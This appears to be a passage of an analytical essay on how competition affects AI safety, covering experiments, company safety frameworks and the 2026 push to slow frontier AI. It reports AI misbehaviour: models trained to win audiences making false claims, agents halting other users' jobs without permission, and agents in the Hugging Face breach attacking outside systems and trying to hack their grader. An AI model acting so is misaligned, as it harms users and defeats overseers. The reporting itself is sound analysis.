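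Success carried over to real people in the one instance El and Zou tested. Human raters preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent, close to its win rate with simulated customers. This shows that simulated customers can teach a model to appeal to real ones, but not that real customers reward dishonesty, because the raters chose between pitches without buying or using anything. A customer who discovers that the case is not silicone can return it and leave a bad review. The simulated audience could not check claims, so the seller faced no penalty for a false one.

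The experiment reproduces well one part of the multipolar trap that Alexander describes. When two influencers use Qwen to write their posts and only one trains it on audience reactions, that influencer wins about 57.5 percent of the contests. If both train it, each is back to 50 percent, but nearly three times as many of their posts contain disinformation.

The influencers would be in a trap, though, only if they ended up worse off than before, for instance because readers had stopped trusting them. El and Zou did not measure any such loss. They also did not vary the amount of competition. A company with no rivals could train a model on the same audience reactions to sell more, and might get the same false claims. Further training of any kind may change how often a model makes things up, so El and Zou could have isolated the effect of selecting winners by training other models on randomly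 chosen messages.

Real companies face more restraints than these models did. American law prohibits deceptive sales practices, and when El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election material, the company's system rejected the job. They found no comparable block for sales or social media. The experiment covers a single round of training, so it cannot show whether dishonesty would keep growing as rivals trained against each other, as a slow catastrophe would require.

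### One agent for each person

People increasingly delegate tasks to AI agents, and those agents have to share things with other people's agents. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested what happens when each person has a separate agent, compared with a single coordinator that serves everyone. They used 77 scenarios in four settings:

- Researchers share a computing budget that is too small for all their jobs.
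- Programmers want their code changes in a software release, but there is not enough time to test them all.
- Urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic, which has to move routine patients to make room.
- Colleagues or friends share a food order or a booking, and one of them has a special request.

In every setting, teams of agents that could message each other did worse on average than the coordinator. For the first two settings, the figures below are the value of completed work as a share of the best possible result. For the clinic, they are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without leaving a displaced patient unbooked.

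| Setting | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the shared orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured the special request about twice as often as the team did. With the computing budget, agents that could not message each other achieved only 7 percent of the best result for Opus 5 and 2 percent for Sonnet 5. But in the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams did better without messaging (81 percent) than with it (69.5 percent).

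Agents often failed by doing nothing. In the computing-budget runs, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. Other agents acted too soon. In the group-order runs, the agent placing the order had nearly always been sent the special request but had read it in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. Agents also changed other people's orders against their wishes in about two thirds to three quarters of these runs, and Claude agents made unsupported claims about people in more than half.

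Some behaviour looked more like deliberate competition. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other researchers' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Although this was unfair to the researchers affected, runs with interference usually achieved more than other runs of the same scenario, perhaps because the interference settled which jobs would go ahead.

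Most of these failures were not multipolar traps, because the agents gained nothing from them. An agent that never acts does not help its own user, and neither does a clinic agent that puts an urgent patient on a waiting list. Much of the problem came from how the agents received information. When GPT-5.6-sol's patients gave all the relevant facts in one call, its team succeeded 93 percent of the time, close to the coordinator's 97 percent. When the facts arrived over several calls, the team's success rate fell to 57 percent, while the coordinator's was still 93 percent.

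When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from any caller, and finish booking before ending the call, Opus 5's success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, higher than the coordinator's. In the group orders, 73 percent of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded when the researchers reran them with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages, compared with 45.5 percent when they reran them without the change.

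The experiment is therefore a better model of colleagues or customers who share a system than of rival companies. Its users could not see the results and then tell their agents to be greedier, so it does not show whether they would keep the cooperative instructions if they could gain by dropping them. Each run also started afresh, so one morning's missed appointments did not make the next morning harder, whereas the losses in a slow catastrophe accumulate.

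Putting one agent in charge helped only under some conditions. In the computing-budget task, a leader always improved the team's results, whether it controlled the jobs or only gave advice, but the researchers had also told these leaders to spend the budget where it would do the most good. In the hardest software-release scenario, a leader without such guidance reduced the Opus 5 team's result from 65 to 38 percent of the best possible. Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's priorities reached 97 percent without a leader. Paliskara and colleagues warn that shared workspaces that arise on their own may have neither a leader nor agreed priorities.

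## AI companies' safety commitments under competition

Unlike the people in the race experiments, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have boards, reputations and public promises to worry about. Since 2023 several of them have published safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they will test for and the safeguards they will add if a model has them. The companies revise these documents and usually explain why, so comparing versions helps test the claim that competition makes developers cut safeguards. The documents are imperfect evidence, because a company can weaken a promise without changing what it does, or break one that is still in the document.

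### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. Anthropic borrowed the idea from the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company committed to pause training or delay release if it became able to build stronger models before it could meet the safeguards for them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

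Anthropic measured the risk from its models against a world without other companies' language models, so it could not excuse a dangerous model of its own by pointing to a rival's. According to a footnote, this was to avoid a "race to the bottom". Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in response to another developer only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments.

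The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, kept the pause but added a different footnote about competitors. Under it, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the risk. It would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The May version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) has the same clause.

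### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of these areas needs strong safeguards before release. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

When OpenAI announced this version in April 2025, it wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future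 of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks.

Anthropic's footnote assumes that a second dangerous model adds little risk once one is already available. This is plausible for some kinds of misuse, because a terrorist who can already get help from one chatbot gains little from another. It is much less plausible for accidents. If each of two companies independently has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a system, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent, so the second company nearly doubles the risk.

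OpenAI's conditions would let it weaken its safeguards in response to a less careful rival, but only if they stayed stronger than the rival's. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and the rival's rated 3, OpenAI could lower its own to just above 3. If every developer had such a clause and used it fully, the others would end up with safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the least careful one.

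### The 2026 rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the safeguards the company plans to adopt whatever others do from a more ambitious list it recommends for the whole industry. There, the company attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

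In 2023 Anthropic cited the danger of a race to the bottom as its reason for ignoring rivals' models. It now cites the same danger as a reason for tying some of its commitments to what rivals do. An appendix lists three such commitments, and the first two concern "highly capable" models, which could replace the company's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
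|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors that have or will soon have such a model can show strong safeguards | To match or exceed their safeguards, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

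None of these commitments covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, where the pressure to cut corners should be greatest. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it does not promise to. The first commitment resembles the result of Armstrong's race model, in which a leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is.

Part of the condition for that first commitment may soon be met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic declared that it had reached its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build, and did not consider its newest released model to have crossed the threshold. The commitment would require a delay only if Anthropic also had clear evidence that no competitor was close. Such evidence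 would be hard to find, because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

The rewrite also added some duties. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If the company justifies going ahead partly by citing the risks that other companies' systems already pose, it must explain how its safeguards compare with theirs. In that case, the report needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on policy changes.

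In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for dropping its commitments openly rather than breaking them silently later. But he thinks the company broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions, and he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

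### Competition or another cause

A company may weaken a promise because of its rivals, but also because it has learned something, because the rule was unworkable, because its leaders changed, or because a government demanded it. Each cause should leave different evidence. For the promise to pause, the evidence is as follows:

| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
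| Competition | The company blames rivals and keeps the rule where they could not gain from it | Anthropic did both |
| Better knowledge | The danger turns out to be smaller, or the safeguard less useful | Tests had become harder to interpret, not more reassuring |
| An unworkable rule | The company could not comply even without rivals | True of the strictest security measures |
| New leadership | The change follows the arrival of new executives | Dario Amodei was chief executive throughout |
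| Government pressure | Officials demand the change | The Pentagon made a demand that week, about a different policy |

The company's explanation is weak evidence by itself, since blaming rivals sounds better than admitting that a promise costs too much. A firm that is really trapped by competition should welcome a rule that binds everyone. Anthropic partly passes this test. It publishes recommendations for the whole industry, and Amodei lists support for SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, among Anthropic's costly decisions. But critics think that a federal bill Anthropic drafted in 2026 would give the government too little power to stop a dangerous model.

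Better knowledge of the risks only partly explains why Anthropic rewrote its policy. Anthropic found that its models were passing the quick tests for biological risk while slower studies gave ambiguous results, which it says made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. But under the old policy, if Anthropic could not show that a model was below a threshold, it had to apply the safeguards for models above it. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) noted that it was getting harder to rule out that its models could automate the work of a junior researcher. This uncertainty made the old rule more likely to apply, and it gave no reason to think that pausing had become less useful.

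A better explanation is that the rule was unworkable. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which concludes that the highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. A company with no rivals would face the same obstacle, but it could wait for that help without falling behind. With rivals, the harder the safeguards are, the longer a company would have to pause and the further it could fall behind. Competition therefore probably explains why Anthropic made its promise depend on rivals, while the difficulty of the next safeguards helps explain why it did so in 2026.

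Government pressure appears to have coincided with the policy change without causing it. On the day Anthropic released the new policy, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave it until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Those limits cover domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons and are not part of the scaling policy. Federal politics may still have had an indirect effect. Anthropic had hoped that governments would eventually impose similar rules on everyone, and it named the anti-regulatory climate as one reason for the rewrite.

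Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones go ahead, "has not yet arisen". It was therefore acting on an expectation that it might have to match a rival's cut, whereas in a textbook race to the bottom the rival has already made the cut. Its position was closer to a stag hunt, in which expecting others to defect is enough reason to defect first.

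Other revisions show less sign of competition. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the time between rounds of testing from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. It said that frequent rounds left too little time for thorough testing. In May 2025, the month it first activated its level 3 safeguards, it removed theft by sophisticated insiders from the threats that level 3 security must stop. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users. It did not mention rivals in either case. Both changes made the policy easier to follow, so unworkable rules explain them at least as well as better knowledge does.

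Shorter testing is similarly ambiguous, because the length of a review alone does not show whether it finds fewer problems. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly cut the time for its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its more frequent releases required tests it could run at that pace, with occasional deeper checks. Nothing is lost if automated tests find the same problems in less time, but if testers find fewer problems because a release date is close, competition is a likely cause.

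### Safeguards that companies added anyway

Developers have also added expensive safeguards while competing. Anthropic built classifiers to meet its level 3 standard. These programs scan users' requests and the model's answers, and block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic reports that the cost was reasonable and that some other companies have built similar classifiers.

OpenAI tightened its safety rules in August 2026 after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI also cited early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company paused two weeks of training and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on hold, according to The Free Press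 Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed until their work met the new requirements, however long that took.

According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20 percent to its computing costs. A rival with the same budget that skipped the monitoring could therefore do about a fifth more work. That is a large disadvantage in a close race, and OpenAI accepted it without any promise that others would do the same.

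OpenAI's new rules are weaker evidence against a race to the bottom than they first appear. A model that escapes from a test can damage the company that built it, so OpenAI had a private reason to prevent another breach, whereas a multipolar trap mainly threatens safeguards that benefit others. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework just as a model was reaching the framework's highest threshold. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was Critical and described stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI describes the new rules as tougher, but it was also deciding for itself what they required.

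Safeguards that mainly protect outsiders are a better test. In an October 2026 reply to a critic, Amodei listed several costly decisions by Anthropic, including filtering very strictly for biological misuse, delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions came at substantial cost, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. On 30 November, Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

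Even a goal with no penalty attached can lead to better safeguards. Anthropic aimed to be able, by January 2027, to find weaknesses in its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October 2026, though it had expressed only moderate confidence that it would.

### A race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can improve safety as well as weaken it. In his "race to the top", a company adopts a good practice, which attracts recruits and customers, and rivals copy the practice to keep up. In the loan-screening example, losing customers was enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and losing recruits could do the same.

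There is good evidence that safety practices spread between AI companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's first policy, according to Anthropic. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledges that two of its safety reports parallel Anthropic's, and that a framework from Meta partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Anthropic had drawn on work by Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a research group now called METR.

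This record does not show that recruits or customers were the cause, because the companies were also talking to governments and reading the same research. Weaker practices may spread in the same way. OpenAI published its clause about rivals six months after Anthropic's footnote, though that does not prove OpenAI copied the idea.

Mowshowitz's deeper objection is that the strategy also speeds up the race. To set an example at the frontier, a company has to build frontier models, and he writes that Anthropic's skill at this is "not entirely a good thing". He discusses a list by Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei was answering, that includes $500 billion in deals for computing power, a team designing the company's own chips, and heavy spending on using AI to accelerate AI research. In November METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according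 to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Calvin's list also quotes a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". If every developer believed this, each would race to be the careful developer in the lead, even if none of them was reckless.

Whether Anthropic's participation makes the race safer depends on how much its competition speeds up rivals and how much its example makes them more careful. METR's finding concerns only Anthropic's own speed. The spread of frameworks shows that Anthropic had some influence on rivals' promises, but not how much that influence lowered the risk. In Armstrong's model, an extra team usually raises the chance of disaster, but the model leaves out the possibility that one team's precautions make another more careful.

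### The law as a floor

Some of these voluntary practices have become legal duties. California's SB 53, also called the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires frontier developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contain similar requirements. Anthropic counts these laws as a success of its original policy. The laws also give each developer less to fear from publishing a framework, because its rivals must publish one too.

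The companies keep their legal duties and their voluntary promises in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers what California and the European Union require, while its Preparedness Framework covers its own approach, including practices that exceed legal requirements. Anthropic also has a compliance framework. The law therefore sets a minimum for company practice. Developers can still weaken promises that exceed this minimum, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and competition can push them to do so.

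The minimum standard is also fairly low. Publishing a framework lets outsiders see what a company has promised, but does not ensure the promise is strict enough. Calvin objects that Anthropic's compliance framework contains no binding rules on models used only internally. This is a serious gap if the danger comes from AI that speeds up AI research, because a developer could use such a system for months before releasing it.

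Congress could also weaken the minimum safety requirements that AI companies must meet. According to Calvin, Anthropic's draft bill would override significant parts of state law, possibly including states' power to block dangerous AI systems. Mowshowitz found the draft stronger in some ways than an existing federal proposal and weaker in others. Because it would displace so much state law, he was not convinced that passing it would be better than passing nothing.

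## The attempt to slow frontier AI in 2026

In 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies said publicly that AI should advance more slowly. Although no law required any company to slow down, by early December Anthropic and OpenAI had each accepted delays without waiting for their rivals, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord on safety checks. The year is therefore a real test of whether competitors can leave a race.

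| Date | Step | Type of commitment | Cost | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic calls for a coordinated slowdown | Conditional on others joining | None | Nothing to check yet |
| July | Employees ask for tools to slow AI development | A request to government | None | Nothing to check yet |
| September | Anthropic, then OpenAI, agree to admit outside evaluators | Unilateral | Staff time and some risk to trade secrets | The evaluators, as far as the company lets them |
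| September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Unilateral | Lost development time | Mainly OpenAI |
| September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Voluntary | Auditors and internal staff | An auditor each company hires |
| November | Anthropic delays its next model | Unilateral | At least six weeks | Mainly Anthropic |
| November | Anthropic keeps new models out of capabilities research for 14 days | Unilateral | Two weeks' use of each model | Anthropic |
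| November | OpenAI proposes shared capability thresholds | Depends on other companies | None yet | Anyone, if companies published comparable scores |
| November | Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Binding if Congress passes it | Two to three months' use of each model | A government agency |

### Warnings from inside the companies

On 4 June Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Marina Favaro, who heads its research institute, published *When AI builds itself* on the company's website. It discusses recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Clark and Favaro wrote that this had not yet happened but could happen sooner than most institutions were prepared for. Anthropic's engineers were already shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. By May, Claude was writing more than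 80 percent of the code added to the company's systems, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Humans May Soon Lose Control'*.

Clark and Favaro thought a slowdown would probably be good if it could be made to work. But in a passage reproduced in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*, they warned that it could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers used it to catch up. A pause by one company would only change who was in front. Anthropic therefore wanted several parties to slow down together, with some way to verify that they had.

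The AI researcher Gary Marcus called this "cost-free" rhetoric about an option Anthropic did not plan to take, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* similarly objects that Anthropic would never have to keep such a pledge because at least one rival would always refuse. Both critics were right that Anthropic had given nothing up. But a sincere company in a stag hunt would also offer to slow down if everyone else did, so the offer alone could not show whether Anthropic meant it.

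In late July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

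The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. An early count found 546 signatures from Anthropic (9.8 percent of its employees), 350 from OpenAI (3.3 percent) and 199 from Google (1.9 percent). Hardly anyone from Elon Musk's xAI signed.

The statement is direct evidence that some people in the race feel trapped in it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that since nobody was willing to stop alone, they had to coordinate to survive. But only about 4 percent of employees at the three companies had signed it, and the rest may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen it.

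Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, thought the wording far too mild. He argued that a bridge would close immediately if engineers disagreed as much about its safety. Mowshowitz answered that so many senior people would not have signed a stronger statement. But the mild wording also let people sign without agreeing on how much progress they would give up, or when.

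### Amodei's plan and his rivals' replies

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had then. He changed his mind partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet.

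His plan had three parts:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company would give outside experts, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and would report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way.
- **Coordination between companies in democratic countries.** They would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei accepted that some of this would need government support, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
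- **Coordination between governments.** The United States and its allies would seek agreements with authoritarian countries, including China, as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours.

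Industry leaders did not all endorse the same thing. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace the frontier and said his company would admit evaluators too. Musk at first replied only "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. He later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would protect the public from misuse of the newest models, but it would let the race continue in private. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an agreement to go slowly is hard to keep because progress is hidden.

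Altman gave more detail on 14 September, in a post described in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI had begun writing a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expected to make a model much more capable. He accepted that such checks would slow the company down and thought they were worth the delay. He also wrote that companies could start without new laws or an antitrust exemption, and that they needed the government mainly for international agreements.

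Within days, OpenAI had matched Anthropic's offer of access for evaluators, without a contract between the companies. The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment similarly copied each other's safe moves. But a company loses much less by admitting evaluators than by falling behind, so the exchange did not show that either company would match a rival's delay.

### The response from Washington

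President Donald Trump rejected the idea. Within three days of Amodei's essay, he called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, The New Indian Express reports. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, refused to give the companies antitrust protection, and an antitrust suit followed on 21 September. A joint limit on the rate of progress needed that protection, but Altman's safety cases did not, because each company could write its own.

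The New Indian Express connects Trump's remark to the race model of Roussel and colleagues, in which a mutual pause is hardest to sustain when the winner takes everything. Leaders who say second place is worthless therefore make an agreement harder to reach, even if they fear a catastrophe as much as anyone.

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of checks. Companies monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees the process.

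Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it created no legal requirements. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the companies said they were committed to the checks whether or not a law required them, and left open the possibility of a later law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Zachary Basu reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

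The Accord spreads the cost of auditing across six rivals, so a company that pays for an auditor loses less ground to the others. But it doesn't limit how fast a company that passes its audits can develop models. On the day of the signing, OpenAI presented a range of new products, including a personal assistant that works more independently. According to Basu, the New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. The internal teams that the companies agreed to set up would help only if executives listened to them.

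The companies met officials again on 3 December and agreed on some deadlines (CNA, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce controls on its models. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then. Outsiders will be able to tell whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but not how much the auditor will find or whether anyone will publish the findings.

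### Anthropic's delay

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, appeared on 30 November 2026. Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of learning from huge amounts of data, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers needed to copy it. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

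He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival were three months behind, a six-week delay would give up nearly half the lead. The delay also freed staff for security work, and Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 issues in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The company had also put off using one frontier model throughout its operations. Its pause in general releases was to last until it got better at detecting misuse.

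Anthropic also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, with a qualified agency able to extend the wait. He compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

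A fixed wait has more effect as the rest of the work speeds up. If a new model takes 180 days to build, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 8 percent. If AI cut the building time to 14 days, the same wait would double the cycle. If each new model helped build the next, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, however fast building became, and a 60-day wait would allow at most six. The wait therefore has little effect at today's speed and would matter most in the runaway case that Amodei fears.

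The rule has a gap, because Anthropic still lets a new model do safety research during the wait, and some of that work also helps make models more capable. Better tools for running experiments, for instance, help researchers who study deception as well as those trying to build a smarter model.

Amodei wrote that a complete pause was neither feasible nor desirable. He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if it included everyone. Amodei's answer would clarify how far competition traps Anthropic. If he would favour such a pause, competition is keeping him from one. If he would not, he wants to keep racing at a lower speed, and competition only makes him go faster than he would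 like.

Roger Dearnaley, commenting on the forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Suppose AI would turn out well 80 percent of the time if Anthropic built it first, but only 60 percent of the time if a rival did. Leaving the race would then make a good outcome less likely. This argument holds if Anthropic's presence doesn't affect how likely a rival's AI is to turn out well. But suppose Anthropic would win half the time, and its presence made everyone hurry enough to lower both figures by 10 percentage points. The overall chance of a good outcome would then be the average of 70 and 50, or 60 percent, the same as if Anthropic had left. Each company can also believe that it is the careful one and use the same argument to stay in the race.

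### OpenAI's thresholds

Pachocki had proposed capability thresholds that all the leading companies would share. OpenAI took up the idea in an essay signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, and published on the same day as Amodei's. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), a company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before taking a model past each threshold. The proposal would also limit how intelligent AI could become relative to people, and this limit could rise as safety methods improved.

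OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and lower scores are better. OpenAI promised to publish its progress on this measure, although rivals could learn from it. Scores are comparable only if companies test their models on the same text, and a model that was trained on that text will score misleadingly well. Later training can also make a model more capable without improving its predictions, so OpenAI accepts that other tests would be needed alongside perplexity.

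The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor the models. Developers now monitor models partly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work. Brockman warned that this may become less effective as models do more reasoning without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

The proposal addresses a lack of trust between companies. OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Brockman said it had also stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects during a push to improve security. Shared thresholds could give OpenAI the assurance that cooperation in a stag hunt requires. But Tech Trenches criticizes OpenAI for giving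 no figure for any threshold, no date and no means of enforcement. OpenAI also wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, and asked every other frontier company to promise the same. Without an agreed test of when control is at risk, nobody could tell whether a company had broken that promise.

### What outsiders could verify

Outsiders cannot easily verify a delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. A reader of the forum post about the delay wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on their later training, as it would have anyway.

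Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim this public. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus is better evidence of a delay. On 26 October, five weeks before the essay, the company told investors that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect it from theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something. The prospectus does not show how much progress Anthropic gave up.

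Embedded evaluators could do better, because they can see training schedules and talk to staff. METR, an outside organization, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and measured the acceleration that Amodei gave as a reason to slow down. It estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed around 80 percent of the increase to Anthropic's own use of AI.

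But according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public has to trust METR's reading of it. Mowshowitz adds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access an employee has, because both have trade secrets to protect. Amodei also did not say that anyone outside the company would check the 14-day wait. He wrote in the same essay that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

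### New models in the same months

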